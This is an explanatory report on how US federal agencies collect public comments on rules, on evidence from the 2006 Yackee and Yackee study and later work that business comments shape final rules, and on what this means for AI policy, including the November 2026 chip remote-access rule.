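# Business influence on US agency rules through public comments, and what it implies for AI regulation

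## How federal agencies collect comments on rules and on AI policy

Much of the law that binds American companies comes from federal agencies rather than directly from Congress. Congress passes a statute in general terms and leaves an agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Department of Commerce, to fill in the details through rules that have the force of law. Agencies publish more than 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Before issuing a binding rule, an agency must generally publish a draft and accept written comments from anyone, a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking.

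Companies and trade associations file comments alongside unions, states, advocacy groups and private citizens. In 2006 the researchers Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee reported that comments from businesses, but not from others, shaped the final text of rules. People now cite that result to predict that industry will shape federal AI policy through comments. But agencies ask for comments in several kinds of proceeding, and the law gives commenters far more leverage in some than in others.

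### From statute to final rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the basic sequence for making a rule. An agency first needs a statute in which Congress gave it power over the subject. It then drafts a proposed rule. If the draft is significant, usually because of its cost or policy importance, the agency sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office. Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, OIRA checks that the rule fits the law, the President's priorities and other agencies' policies. For the most expensive rules, roughly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, the agency must also supply an analysis of costs, benefits and feasible alternatives. OIRA reviews the proposed rule before the public sees any text, and reviews the final rule before it comes out.

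The agency publishes the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority there. The comment window usually lasts 30 to 60 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025). Most comments arrive through regulations.gov and go into the docket, the rule's public file.

The APA lets "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments" and requires the agency to consider them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). The agency can then keep its draft, revise it or drop it. Courts require the final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so an agency cannot respond to comments by making changes that nobody could have anticipated. The final rule includes a statement of its basis and purpose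 and normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. An agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule.

### Why a detailed comment carries weight

The public has a right to take part in this procedure, but an agency may read ten thousand objections and still issue its draft unchanged. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the APA does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. Both used to read and answer comments in federal posts, and they warn that a high count can hide the few submissions with information an agency could use. Mass comment campaigns, in which one group organizes many identical or nearly identical comments, raise the count without adding new arguments, so an agency can answer a hundred thousand copies of a letter with one response.

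A comment has force because the agency has a duty to answer it. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that agencies must respond to significant comments, and that anyone who believes an agency broke the procedure can seek review in court. "Significant" means, roughly, that the point would cast doubt on the rule if it were correct, so merely stating opposition is not enough. Suppose a manufacturer submits test data suggesting that the agency's cost estimate is too low by a factor of five. The agency can rebut the data in writing or change the rule. If it does neither, a judge may later treat the missing response as grounds for striking the rule down, so a small change to the rule may well be the agency's easiest option.

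This arrangement favors commenters who can pay for data and lawyers. These are often businesses, though environmental nonprofits brought several of the 2025 lawsuits that Hart-Curran and Kranz describe. The procedure alone therefore suggests that well-resourced commenters have an advantage, and that companies have one only to the extent that they are well resourced.

### Requests for information

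Like a proposed rule, a request for information (RFI), which some agencies call a request for comment, appears in the *Federal Register* with a deadline for responses. But it contains no draft rule, and the agency need not follow it with one. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires agencies to consider comments and explain the outcome when they issue binding rules, but not when they issue general statements of policy. If an agency ignores a respondent's evidence, the respondent will usually have no final rule to challenge in court.

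The best-known federal AI consultations are of this kind. In February 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An executive order had directed the department to consult the public and report to the President. The report, published that July, recommended monitoring these models rather than restricting them and placed no legal obligation on developers.

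The consultation on the AI Action Plan began on February 6, 2025, two weeks after President Trump signed an executive order requiring the plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ran it through NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, and asked which priority actions the plan should include. Comments closed on March 15. NITRD's *Comments Received* page holds 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and submissions the office judged non-responsive. The White House published the plan in July 2025. It lists policies for the government to pursue, some of which would need a rulemaking or a statute to bind companies.

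Responses to a request for information (RFI) can still influence policy because officials have not yet committed to a text. A good submission may supply an idea that appears in a plan and, years later, in a proposed rule. This influence is hard to show because there is no earlier draft to compare with the final document. If a passage resembles a company's submission, officials may have taken it from the submission, or they may already have held the same view.

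### When agencies skip prior comment

Agencies can issue some binding rules without taking public comments first. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve military or foreign affairs, agency personnel, or grants, loans, benefits or contracts. Congress can exempt other subjects by statute. An agency can also skip notice and comment when it finds for "good cause" that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest."

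Courts read this good cause exception narrowly. The standard case for "impracticable" is an urgent safety threat, such as a defect that an air accident investigation has just revealed. "Unnecessary" covers technical corrections and cases where the agency has no choice, for instance because a court has already struck down the old rule.

Agencies that use the exception often still take comments after issuing a rule. A direct final rule takes effect after a comment period unless someone objects. If someone does, the agency is supposed to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal. An interim final rule usually binds people on publication, while the agency collects comments and promises a revised version. GAO examined 116 interim final rules with large economic effects issued between January 2013 and January 2025, and found that agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Agencies asked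 for comments afterward on 99% of the interim rules.

Late comments have less influence than early ones. GAO's earlier work, covering 2003 to 2010, found that agencies frequently amended or finalized rules in response to late comments, but did not respond to comments on about a third of major interim final rules. A separate analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies never issued a final version to replace 69% of interim final rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term.

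How often agencies skip prior comment depends heavily on what one counts. For 2025, the most useful figure comes from an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025). In *Access Denied*, its analyst Minovi (2025) counted 182 final rules that bypassed comment at the EPA and the Departments of Agriculture, Energy, Health and Human Services, the Interior, and Transportation.

| Period | Rules counted | Share issued without a prior proposal | Source |
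|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2010 | Major rules (large economic effect) | 35% | Congressional Research Service, citing GAO |
| 2003–2010 | Non-major rules | 44% | Congressional Research Service, citing GAO |
| January 2013 – January 2025 | Major rules; only interim and direct final rules count as skipping | 11% (128 of 1,177) | GAO |
| January 20 – July 31, 2025 | All final rules at six agencies | About 30% (182 of roughly 600) | Minovi |

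These rows can't be read as a trend because GAO's newer count leaves out some kinds of rule that its older count included, and Minovi's count covers six agencies over six months. Her 30% is no higher than the older government-wide figures, so it does not show that agencies skipped comment more often in 2025 than before.

The reasons agencies gave for skipping public comment are stronger evidence of change. In April 2025 President Trump directed agency heads to invoke good cause when repealing regulations they considered unlawful. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, repeated this in October and promised faster review, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies have so far cited a regulation's unlawfulness as good cause, though some went further. The Department of Energy, for example, repealed a limit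 on water flow from showerheads and gave no reason beyond the President's order.

For 2026, only individual cases are available, not a total. In February, the Justice Department changed immigration appeals by interim final rule, and a federal district court threw out the parts it thought needed prior comment. The government has appealed. In April, the National Marine Fisheries Service opened a protected area of the Atlantic to commercial fishing without taking comments, saying that a presidential proclamation left it no choice.

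When an agency skips the comment period, companies lose the chance to correct a rule and the time to prepare for it, as Bloomberg Government noted, but they can also benefit. In July 2025 the EPA extended oil and gas companies' deadlines for meeting emission standards by interim final rule. Environmental groups sued, the agency issued a final version in December, and the court then dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. The companies had their extension throughout. An industry can get what it wants from an agency without a comment period, and a study of dockets would miss such cases.

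### The chip-access rule of November 2026

AI policy also has a binding rule with late comment. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a license to export advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the bureau had already declined to enforce.

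The bureau issued an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterward. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm suggests that affected companies consider raising concerns, particularly about the computing threshold that triggers the license requirement, either directly or through trade associations.

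The legal basis is probably a statutory exemption for export controls rather than good cause. A section of the U.S. Code that dates from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and court review, with limited exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this exemption ten days earlier in another export rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and the exemption very likely covers the chip rule too.

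If so, a company that objects has little of the leverage that commenters usually have. The APA does not require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to answer, and the company generally cannot use the APA to sue if it doesn't. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, credits the policy's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not to BIS. Data centers that already serve the restricted customers need a license within 90 days of the effective date, about a month after comments close. The rule is as binding on companies as any other, but its commenters have little more legal power over the outcome than people who answer an RFI.

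### Taking part, influence, bias and capture

Arguments about industry and regulation often move from one claim to a much stronger one. A hypothetical case helps distinguish the two. An agency proposes that vendors of automated hiring software report serious errors within ten days. The vendors' trade association comments that nobody can trace an error that fast and asks for thirty days. A labor union asks for five. The final rule allows thirty days.

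Both groups took part, but the association had influence only if the agency would not have settled on thirty days without its comment. OIRA may have already pressed for thirty days, or agency staff may have spotted the problem themselves. In either case, the association got what it wanted without influencing the outcome. Business bias means that, across many rules, comments from companies and trade associations change final outcomes more than comments from everyone else do, so one case cannot establish it. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, that the industry's own efforts turned regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's.

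Judging that charge requires some view of the public interest. If job applicants do better with accurate reports after thirty days than with guesswork after ten, the association may have influenced the rule in a way that benefited the public. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on drug regulation, argues that a rule matching a group's wishes does not by itself show capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which he edited with David Moss, he asks anyone who alleges capture to give a testable account of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it toward the industry. They must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to explain it. Carpenter's earlier article "Protection without Capture" (2004) argued that an agency approving new products can end up favoring established firms even when no industry controls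 it.

Researchers can find evidence of influence by comparing comments with the text of rules, and evidence of business bias if they study enough rules. To show capture, they would also need a measure of the public interest, which a docket does not contain.

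## The 2006 study and its measure of business influence

Before 2006, researchers who looked for business bias in agency rules mostly did not find it. Marissa Martino Golden's 1998 article "Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process" examined who comments and whose views agencies heed. Organized groups filed most comments, but she found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Nixon, Howard and DeWitt reached a similar conclusion in 2002 after studying comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

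Some scholars doubted that comments changed much for anyone. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019), a review of the field by Yackee, who co-wrote the 2006 study, lists Golden among those who argued that few major changes happen during the comment period. But *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites the same Golden article as evidence that comments frequently change regulations. Both readings can be right if agencies often adjust details but seldom reverse a main decision.

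### What the study found

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They reported that business commenters "hold important influence over the content of final rules" and that non-business commenters do not. They also found that business influence grows with businesses' share of the commenters on a rule. Both results contradicted the earlier studies, and they concluded that the comment procedure had not made agency policymaking as democratic as some of its admirers had suggested.

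The study covers 1,700 comments but only thirty-odd outcomes, because each rule has one final text however many people comment on it. With so few outcomes, a modest effect can easily go undetected, so a finding of no influence for non-business commenters is weaker evidence than a finding of influence for businesses. The claim of bias depends on the difference in influence between the two groups, which takes more data to establish than the influence of either one.

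### How coders turn a docket into a score

*Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (Yackee 2006), a companion study, compared almost 1,500 comments with the text of 40 rules from four federal agencies. Earlier work had often treated interest groups as influencing agencies indirectly, for instance through Congress, and Yackee wanted to test their direct influence. According to her 2019 review, human coders read each comment, the draft rule and the final rule. They scored the overall change between draft and final, and how far the agency had adopted the main changes that commenters requested.

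To see how such scoring works, suppose an agency proposes three duties for warehouses that use forklifts and receives ten comments. Six come from warehouse companies and their trade association, two from unions, one from a safety charity and one from a state labor office. The companies want lighter duties, the unions and the charity want stricter ones, and the state office only asks what counts as a forklift.

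| Duty | Proposed rule | Companies' request | Unions' and charity's request | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect each forklift | Every day | Every week | Every shift | Every day |
| Keep inspection records | Five years | One year | No change | One year |
| Retrain drivers | Every year | Every three years | Every six months | Every three years |

In the simplest version of the method, a coder scores a comment −1 if it asks for less regulation, +1 if it asks for more and 0 if it asks for neither. The six business comments average −1. The other four average +0.75, because the state office scores 0 and the rest score +1. The final rule is lighter than the draft, so it also scores −1, which is the direction the companies wanted and the opposite of what the unions and the charity wanted. The companies got two of their three specific requests, and the unions and the charity got neither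 of their two.

One rule can't establish influence, so the evidence has to come from many rules on which companies make different requests. If companies always ask for lighter regulation and agencies always soften their drafts, the scores will match on every rule even if nobody at the agency reads a comment. The pattern becomes persuasive when final rules get lighter where companies ask for that, get stricter or stay the same where companies ask for that, and show no such relationship with other commenters' requests.

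In the forty-rule study, Yackee found that the direction in which rules moved corresponded strongly to the direction commenters favored. The final text also often included specific recommendations from interest groups. The business-bias study goes further by separating businesses from other commenters.

### Why business comments might carry more weight

The most likely explanations are information and money. As Yackee notes, most rules spread their benefits over the whole public but impose their costs on particular industries, so the affected companies have the strongest reason to comment. They also have specialized knowledge. The officials who draft rules often have their jobs because of their technical expertise, and they tend to favor arguments based on data, which ordinary citizens rarely supply. Yackee cites a 2007 study by Jewell and Bero of a California rule on workplace ergonomics,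 which suggests that officials paid more attention to abstract and technical arguments than to moral and personal ones. Complexity can also reduce opposition. Pagliari and Young (2016) found that as financial rules became more technical, fewer types of participants helped write them.

The law professor Richard Pierce (2015) shows how strong the difference in motive can be with an example in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*. He imagines an air quality rule worth $3 billion to 300 million people that costs ten companies $1 billion. The rule is worth having, but each member of the public has only $10 at stake, so it would make no sense for any of them to spend more than that on learning about the issue. Each company has $100 million at stake, so it could spend a tenth of that on lawyers and consultants and still come out far ahead if the agency drops the rule. The ten companies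 can also organize much more easily than 300 million people can.

Courts widen the gap. Pierce argues that the duty to answer significant comments gives agencies a powerful incentive to make the changes that regulated companies want. The threat of a lawsuit also favors companies, because judges always let a company challenge a rule that imposes costs on it but often refuse to hear a person who would have benefited from a rule the agency declined to issue.

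Some evidence counts against the legal explanation. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies answered comments about a rule's legal foundation in much more detail than other comments, yet rarely changed policy because of them. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore lead agencies to explain a rule at greater length more often than it leads them to change it. This doesn't refute Pierce's argument, since a company can also create legal risk without commenting on a rule's legal foundation, by submitting cost data that the agency can't rebut.

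How worrying the finding is depends on which explanation is right. If officials respond to good data and companies happen to supply most of it, a union with equally good data should do just as well, but better data won't help the union if officials respond to companies because they are companies. In a 2015 survey experiment, Yackee found that participants in rulemaking believed agencies were more responsive to business than to ordinary citizens. That is evidence only of what participants believe, and they could have had either explanation in mind.

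### Weak points in the design

The rules in the 2006 study drew an average of roughly fifty comments each, and all of those comments combined are fewer than many single mass comment campaigns produce. Most of the rules probably mattered a good deal to one industry and very little to the general public, which are the conditions in which companies are likely to do best. On a widely publicized rule, an agency hears from more people and has Congress watching.

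*When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. So agencies do respond to comments on major rules, but the 42% covers all commenters and doesn't measure whether businesses did better than others.

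The choice of agencies also matters. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites the 2006 study as evidence that comments influenced rules at the Department of Labor. Employers' natural opponents there are unions, which have lawyers and permanent staff. It would be more surprising if non-business commenters lacked influence at such an agency than at one where business's opponents are scattered consumers. The same pattern may not hold at an agency that regulates, say, software.

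Scoring by direction ignores how much a rule changed. If the agency in the forklift example had abolished driver training, the final rule would still score −1, the same as it does for a shorter record-keeping period and less frequent training. Counting the requests that an agency grants has a similar flaw, because a commenter who wins three wording corrections looks more successful than one who wins the only change that costs anybody money.

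A more serious problem is that the method counts changes to a proposed rule and misses influence that kept a rule from changing. Suppose the unions had liked the proposed forklift rule and written only to support it. If the agency then kept daily inspections despite six objections, the unions' comments may well have been the reason, but the unions would get no credit in a score based on change. People who are content with a draft may not write at all. When an agency proposes a strict rule, companies will tend to ask for a looser one and everyone else will tend to support the draft, so only the companies can score as influential.

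Lobbying before the proposal creates the opposite error. Companies that persuaded officials while officials were drafting the rule have less to ask for later, so comparing the draft with the final text leaves out their biggest successes. It is hard to say which error is larger, or whether they cancel out.

The agency and the companies may also have agreed already. The study's design partly guards against this, because officials who had held the industry's view all along could have put it in the proposed rule, and a comparison of draft and final text would then show no movement. But officials can change their minds between the two for reasons unrelated to comments, such as new research, a court decision or an instruction from the White House. They may also propose more than they expect to keep, to leave room for concessions. In each case, companies might ask for a change that was coming anyway.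 Yackee writes that most quantitative research on rulemaking relies on observational data, which makes definitive statements about causes difficult. "Influence" in the 2006 study is therefore best read as a strong association between what businesses requested and what agencies did, with comments as a plausible cause. Even proof that comments caused the changes would not be proof of capture, a point for which Yackee cites the 2006 article.

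### Preference for business or deference to the larger side

Agencies may lean toward whichever side dominates the comments. This would explain the finding that business influence rises with the business share of comments, and it is less troubling than favoritism toward business. McKay and Yackee reported such a tendency in 2007 in "Interest Group Competition on Federal Agency Rules."

An agency can appear to favor business when it is only following the majority of commenters. Suppose an agency always sides with the majority, whoever they are, on thirty rules where businesses want less regulation and everyone else wants more. If businesses are the majority on twenty-five of the rules, they win those twenty-five and the others win five. A researcher who compares the two groups would see a large advantage for business. But the agency has no preference for business, and businesses won more often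 because they outnumbered the other commenters on most of the rules.

The main finding of the 2006 study is somewhat at odds with the explanation that agencies simply follow the majority of commenters. If they did, non-business commenters should have influenced the rules where they were the majority, but the study found no influence from them. This argument is weak if businesses were the majority on nearly every rule, because the sample would then include too few other rules to test it.

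An agency may side with the majority because a lopsided docket contains few arguments on the other side, not because the agency counts comments. An official who reads nine detailed objections and no detailed defense has many problems to solve and little to quote in support of the draft. Consistent with this, Yackee's review suggests that business may be especially influential when other kinds of participants do not counter it. The type of rule could also produce the pattern by itself. Businesses dominate the comments on narrow technical rules, and those may be the rules on which an agency can most easily give way.

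The companion papers do less to confirm the 2006 result than their number suggests. Yackee's review mentions McKay and Yackee alongside the forty-rule study. It also describes another of her 2006 articles, which found that agencies respond less to interest groups when Congress has given clear instructions. The review says that article used 40 rules and almost 1,500 comments, very likely the same collection as the forty-rule study. The business-bias study reports almost 1,700 comments, so its data are not identical, though many of the rules may overlap. Susan Webb Yackee is an author of all four papers. Their agreement is reassuring about the scoring, but it is weaker evidence than the same finding from four teams studying four separate sets of rules.

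If agencies follow the weight of argument in the docket, unions, charities and states can reduce business influence by filing more and better comments, but if agencies prefer business as such, more comments from the other side will change little. The best test of the two explanations would be rules on which businesses were heavily outnumbered by opponents whose comments were equally detailed, or on which companies opposed each other.

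## Later evidence on when business comments change rules

Yackee and Yackee compared proposed rules with final ones, which covers only part of a rule's history. Later researchers have looked separately at the drafting stage, the comment period and White House review. Several found that businesses had more influence than other groups, but how much more varies greatly with the agency and with who else took part.

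### Before the proposed rule

Some agencies open a rulemaking with an advance notice, which asks the public questions before any draft exists. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) used these notices to study private lobbying. She chose 19 rules from seven transportation agencies, sampled the people who had commented on the notices, and surveyed 133 of them by telephone about whether they had also talked to officials off the record. Coders recorded whether each agency then moved toward more or less regulation, and whether the respondent had wanted that. Abandoning a planned regulation counted as a move toward less, so the method could detect rules that lobbying had stopped, which a comparison of proposed and final text cannot do.

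Respondents who had talked to officials privately had an estimated 82% chance of the outcome going in the direction they wanted, compared with 58% for those who had not. But there were only 19 separate outcomes among the 133 respondents, and people may be more likely to call an official who already agrees with them.

Governments, mostly state transportation departments, accounted for 39% of the private contacts. Companies and trade associations accounted for 31%, the same share as unions, advocacy groups, academics and private citizens combined. Of the three groups, businesses rated their own influence lowest. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but the contact figures alone show that early lobbying can matter without favoring business.

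*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) counted the contacts that the EPA had logged for 90 rules on toxic air pollutants, each covering one industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. Before the EPA proposed a rule, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency, state regulators had nine and public interest groups had 0.7. The EPA's formal requests for information led to a further 86 written communications per rule.

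Those requests help explain the gap. The EPA had to base each limit on what the cleanest plants in an industry achieved, and the plants' owners had much of the data. Some companies did more than answer questions. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who led a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started its own. The official thought the draft had a tremendous impact, but this is hard to check because there was no earlier agency draft to compare it with.

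### During the comment period

The imbalance continued after the EPA published its proposals. Industry filed 81% of the comments on the air-toxics rules. Public interest groups filed 4%, and they filed none on more than half of the rules. Wagner and colleagues classified the significant changes that the EPA described in its final rules and found that 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

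The courts' logical outgrowth test may account for part of that difference, because deleting a requirement is less likely to surprise anyone than adding one. The figures are also uncertain, because the EPA generally did not name the industry commenters behind a change. The researchers instead assumed that industry had asked for every weakening and public interest groups for every strengthening. Their coders also agreed poorly on how many changes had strengthened a rule.

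Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) avoids some of this guesswork, because the SEC cites individual letters in footnotes when it explains a change. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) examined 6,621 letters on 25 corporate governance rules. Only 327 came from public companies, which the paper counted separately from trade associations and investment firms. With help from a language model, the researchers sorted the letters and 49 material changes between the proposed and final rules by whether they favored managers (less oversight, lower compliance costs) or shareholders.

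Each time the SEC cites a letter while explaining a change to a proposed rule, the letter gains a point if the change went the way its sender wanted and loses a point if it went the other way. For example, the SEC proposed that executives wait 120 days before trading under a new stock-trading plan. Chevron and FedEx called that too long, while the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, wanted a long wait. The final rule cut the minimum to about 90 days, so the companies' letters each gained a point and the AFL-CIO's lost one.

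Du and colleagues compared each group with academics who wrote about the same rule, since academics have expertise but usually no money at stake.

| Who wrote the letter | Letters favoring managers | Citations, compared with academics | Net points per letter, compared with academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public companies | 96% | 69% more | 0.35 higher |
| Law firms and legal consultants | 77% | 76% more | 0.42 higher |
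| Trade associations | 74% | More | No clear difference |
| Institutional investors | 23% | More | No clear difference |
| Labor unions | About 2% at most | More | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 8% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The companies' lead remained when the researchers controlled for a letter's length and sophistication. They suggest that the SEC gives some commenters more weight because of who they are, perhaps because those commenters can afford to sue. But a language model rated the letters' sophistication from 1 to 10, and that score can't show whether a letter contained the one piece of data the SEC needed.

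Some of the companies' points may also come from changes that the SEC would have made anyway, since 28 of its changes favored managers and only 13 favored shareholders. The trade associations' scores are partial evidence against this, because they did not clearly outscore the academics even though nearly three-quarters of their letters also favored managers. Du and colleagues do not claim that the letters caused the changes, because a company that writes may also be meeting officials in private.

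The companies' shareholders may not have benefited. When the SEC cited a company's letter in support of a change that favored managers, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market in the three days around the final rule. When a company had asked for such a change but the SEC did not cite its letter in support, its shares rose by an average of 0.7%. Companies' letters may therefore reflect managers' interests more than shareholders' interests, at least on rules about how managers answer to shareholders.

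Alexander Love's "Hearing, not heeding" (2026) covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) reports that Love found no responsive change in the rule's text for roughly two-thirds of the citations to comments. The companies' 69% lead in citations at the SEC may therefore overstate their lead in getting rules changed, and the points in the last column are better evidence. Love's figure alone isn't evidence against business bias, however, because it combines all citations, and companies could be overrepresented in the third that did come with a change.

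### Individual duties in EPA rules

In their own study, Fan and Yao broke rules into obligations, which are single binding duties such as a deadline, an emission limit or a reporting requirement. A long rule can contain hundreds of these, and most commenters care about only a few. Of the 786,197 comments the EPA received between 2010 and 2022, they selected 70,075 on 36 rulemakings, favoring those that had attracted a lot of attention. They used a language model to identify the obligations and match comments to them, and checked samples of its work by hand. They then used software to compare the proposed and final wording and determine whether the EPA had kept, revised or dropped each obligation.

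Twenty-nine of the rulemakings had usable obligations, 12,243 in total. Commenters addressed only 684 of these, and 168 drew five or more commenters. The EPA revised or dropped 69.0% of those 168, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

That gap could appear even if the EPA ignored every comment. Suppose one rulemaking has 100 obligations, 20 of them heavily addressed in comments, and the agency revises 80% of each kind. A second rulemaking also has 100 obligations, but only five are heavily addressed, and the agency revises 40% of each kind. Across the two rulemakings, the agency has revised 72% of the heavily addressed obligations and 58% of the others, although comments made no difference in either one. The gap appears because the agency revised more obligations in the rulemaking that drew more comments.

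Fan and Yao therefore compared obligations within the same rulemaking. Obligations that drew heavy attention from commenters had 1.54 times the odds of being revised, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 2.87. The true effect could be a slight decrease in the odds, no change, or almost a tripling, and the sample of 168 heavily addressed obligations is too small to tell which.

Other results suggest that comments explain a fairly small part of what changes. Most of the obligations that the EPA revised had attracted no comments, and commenters had addressed only three of the 210 that it dropped entirely. Fan and Yao think that White House review, deadlines, lawsuits and the agency's own technical reconsideration probably explain more. The EPA also revised 68.3% of the obligations that had at least one supporter and 62.3% of those that had at least one opponent. Some obligations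 had both, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agency doesn't simply change whatever people object to.

The evidence about who benefits is weaker. Fan and Yao sorted the heavily addressed obligations that the EPA had reworded into those with only editorial changes and those with changes that would alter what a company has to do. Organizations were the majority of commenters on 13 of the 15 obligations with only editorial changes and on 57 of the 100 with substantive changes. This roughly fits *When Will They Listen?*, which found that requests for clearer wording succeeded more often than substantive ones. But the pattern is unclear within single rulemakings, and it depends on how Fan and Yao identified organizations. The EPA data they used omit organizations' names, so they inferred from each comment's title whether an organization or an individual had sent it. Under a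 stricter version of that test, organizations were the majority on only four of 111 heavily addressed obligations, too few to compare.

These results qualify the 2006 finding but don't refute it. Yackee and Yackee asked whether a whole rule moved in the direction businesses wanted. Fan and Yao recorded whether the EPA rewrote a particular duty, so their data don't distinguish a company that got a duty loosened from one that saw it tightened. Their "organizations" can include unions and environmental groups as well as companies, so they never compare business with everyone else. They also studied one agency from 2010 to 2022, while the 2006 study covered rules from several agencies between 1994 and 2001.

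Their most useful contribution is the comparison within rulemakings. An association that looks strong across many rules can become much less certain when researchers compare outcomes within the same rulemaking. The 2006 study had only one outcome per rule, which made this comparison impossible, so the type of rule may explain part of its result.

### During White House review and after publication

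A change that OIRA requests when it reviews a final rule can look like a response to comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, isolated this stage by comparing the text that agencies sent to OIRA with the text they later published. Their sample was 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups lobbied on only 126 of them during the review. The two versions of those 126 rules differed by 18% on average.

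Each additional meeting that only industry groups attended was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change in the text. For meetings that only public interest groups attended, the estimate was larger, at about 5 points, but so imprecise that the true figure could easily be zero. Haeder and Yackee conclude that rules are more likely to change when only industry lobbies, but not when only public interest groups do. A more cautious reading is that they had enough data to detect an association for industry but too little to say much about public interest groups.

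They also measured how much the text changed, but not whether the changes favored the lobbyists. Their two examples suggest that the changes sometimes do. Drug industry lobbyists asked for more time before a rule on an asthma drug took effect, and the final version gave them an extra year. In the other case, the union for Social Security's administrative law judges met with the White House reviewers about a rule limiting the judges' discretion. The final version turned a mandatory program for scheduling hearings into a three-year pilot and removed a minimum number of cases per year. Unions can evidently benefit from OIRA review too, at least when nobody is lobbying hard against them.

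Bargaining can continue after an agency publishes a rule if someone sues and the agency would rather settle. Wagner and colleagues describe an EPA rule on wood preserving that drew 267 commenters, only three of whom went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won several points during the comment period but did not join the lawsuit, and the litigation undid some of those gains. A study that stopped at the final rule would have recorded them as successes for the environmental groups.

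### Evidence against a general preference for business

If agencies favored business as such, they should also favor it when companies petition for a new rule or a change to an old one, as the APA lets anyone do. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, tracked every rulemaking petition filed with three agencies outside environmental policy from 2000 to early 2016. Businesses filed more petitions than public interest groups and individuals did, and by some measures they succeeded more often. But their successes were mostly technical updates and modest relief from outdated requirements. The agencies largely ignored ambitious petitions, especially ones that might have helped a company shut out its competitors. Walters found little evidence of capture and thinks the agencies cared more about making small improvements to existing rules than about who was asking.

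The three agencies may not be typical, and Walters describes a more troubling case at the EPA. In May 2017, a group of electric utilities petitioned the agency to loosen a 2015 rule on the disposal of coal ash. The EPA granted the petition four months later and signed a looser rule in July 2018. The utilities got what they wanted quickly, but they asked a few months after a new president had taken office with plans to deregulate, so the EPA might well have loosened the rule without a petition.

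Steven Balla and colleagues reported in 2022 that mass comment campaigns have only a weak effect. This counts against another explanation for the 2006 result, that agencies side with whoever sends more comments, because campaigns should then be very effective. Du and colleagues left more than 400,000 form letters to the SEC out of their main analysis, almost all of them on the shareholders' side. The SEC cited 13% of these, compared with 23% of the other letters.

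*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that suggests a reason. Individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while well-resourced groups send very long comments that seem designed to build a record for a later lawsuit. A mass comment campaign might still work indirectly by drawing in members of Congress, but this may not help much at the SEC. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found that between 2010 and 2022 the SEC responded more to the quality of a member's comment than to whether the member chaired a committee or belonged to the majority party.

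### When business influence is best supported

The case that businesses influence rules is strongest for technical rules that cost one industry money and that few other people follow. The air-toxics rules fit this description closely, and companies had the data, talked to the EPA for years before the proposal and often faced no organized opponent. The transportation rules show how much the lack of an organized opponent matters. State governments had their own engineers and their own reasons to contact the agency, and businesses had no visible advantage in private lobbying.

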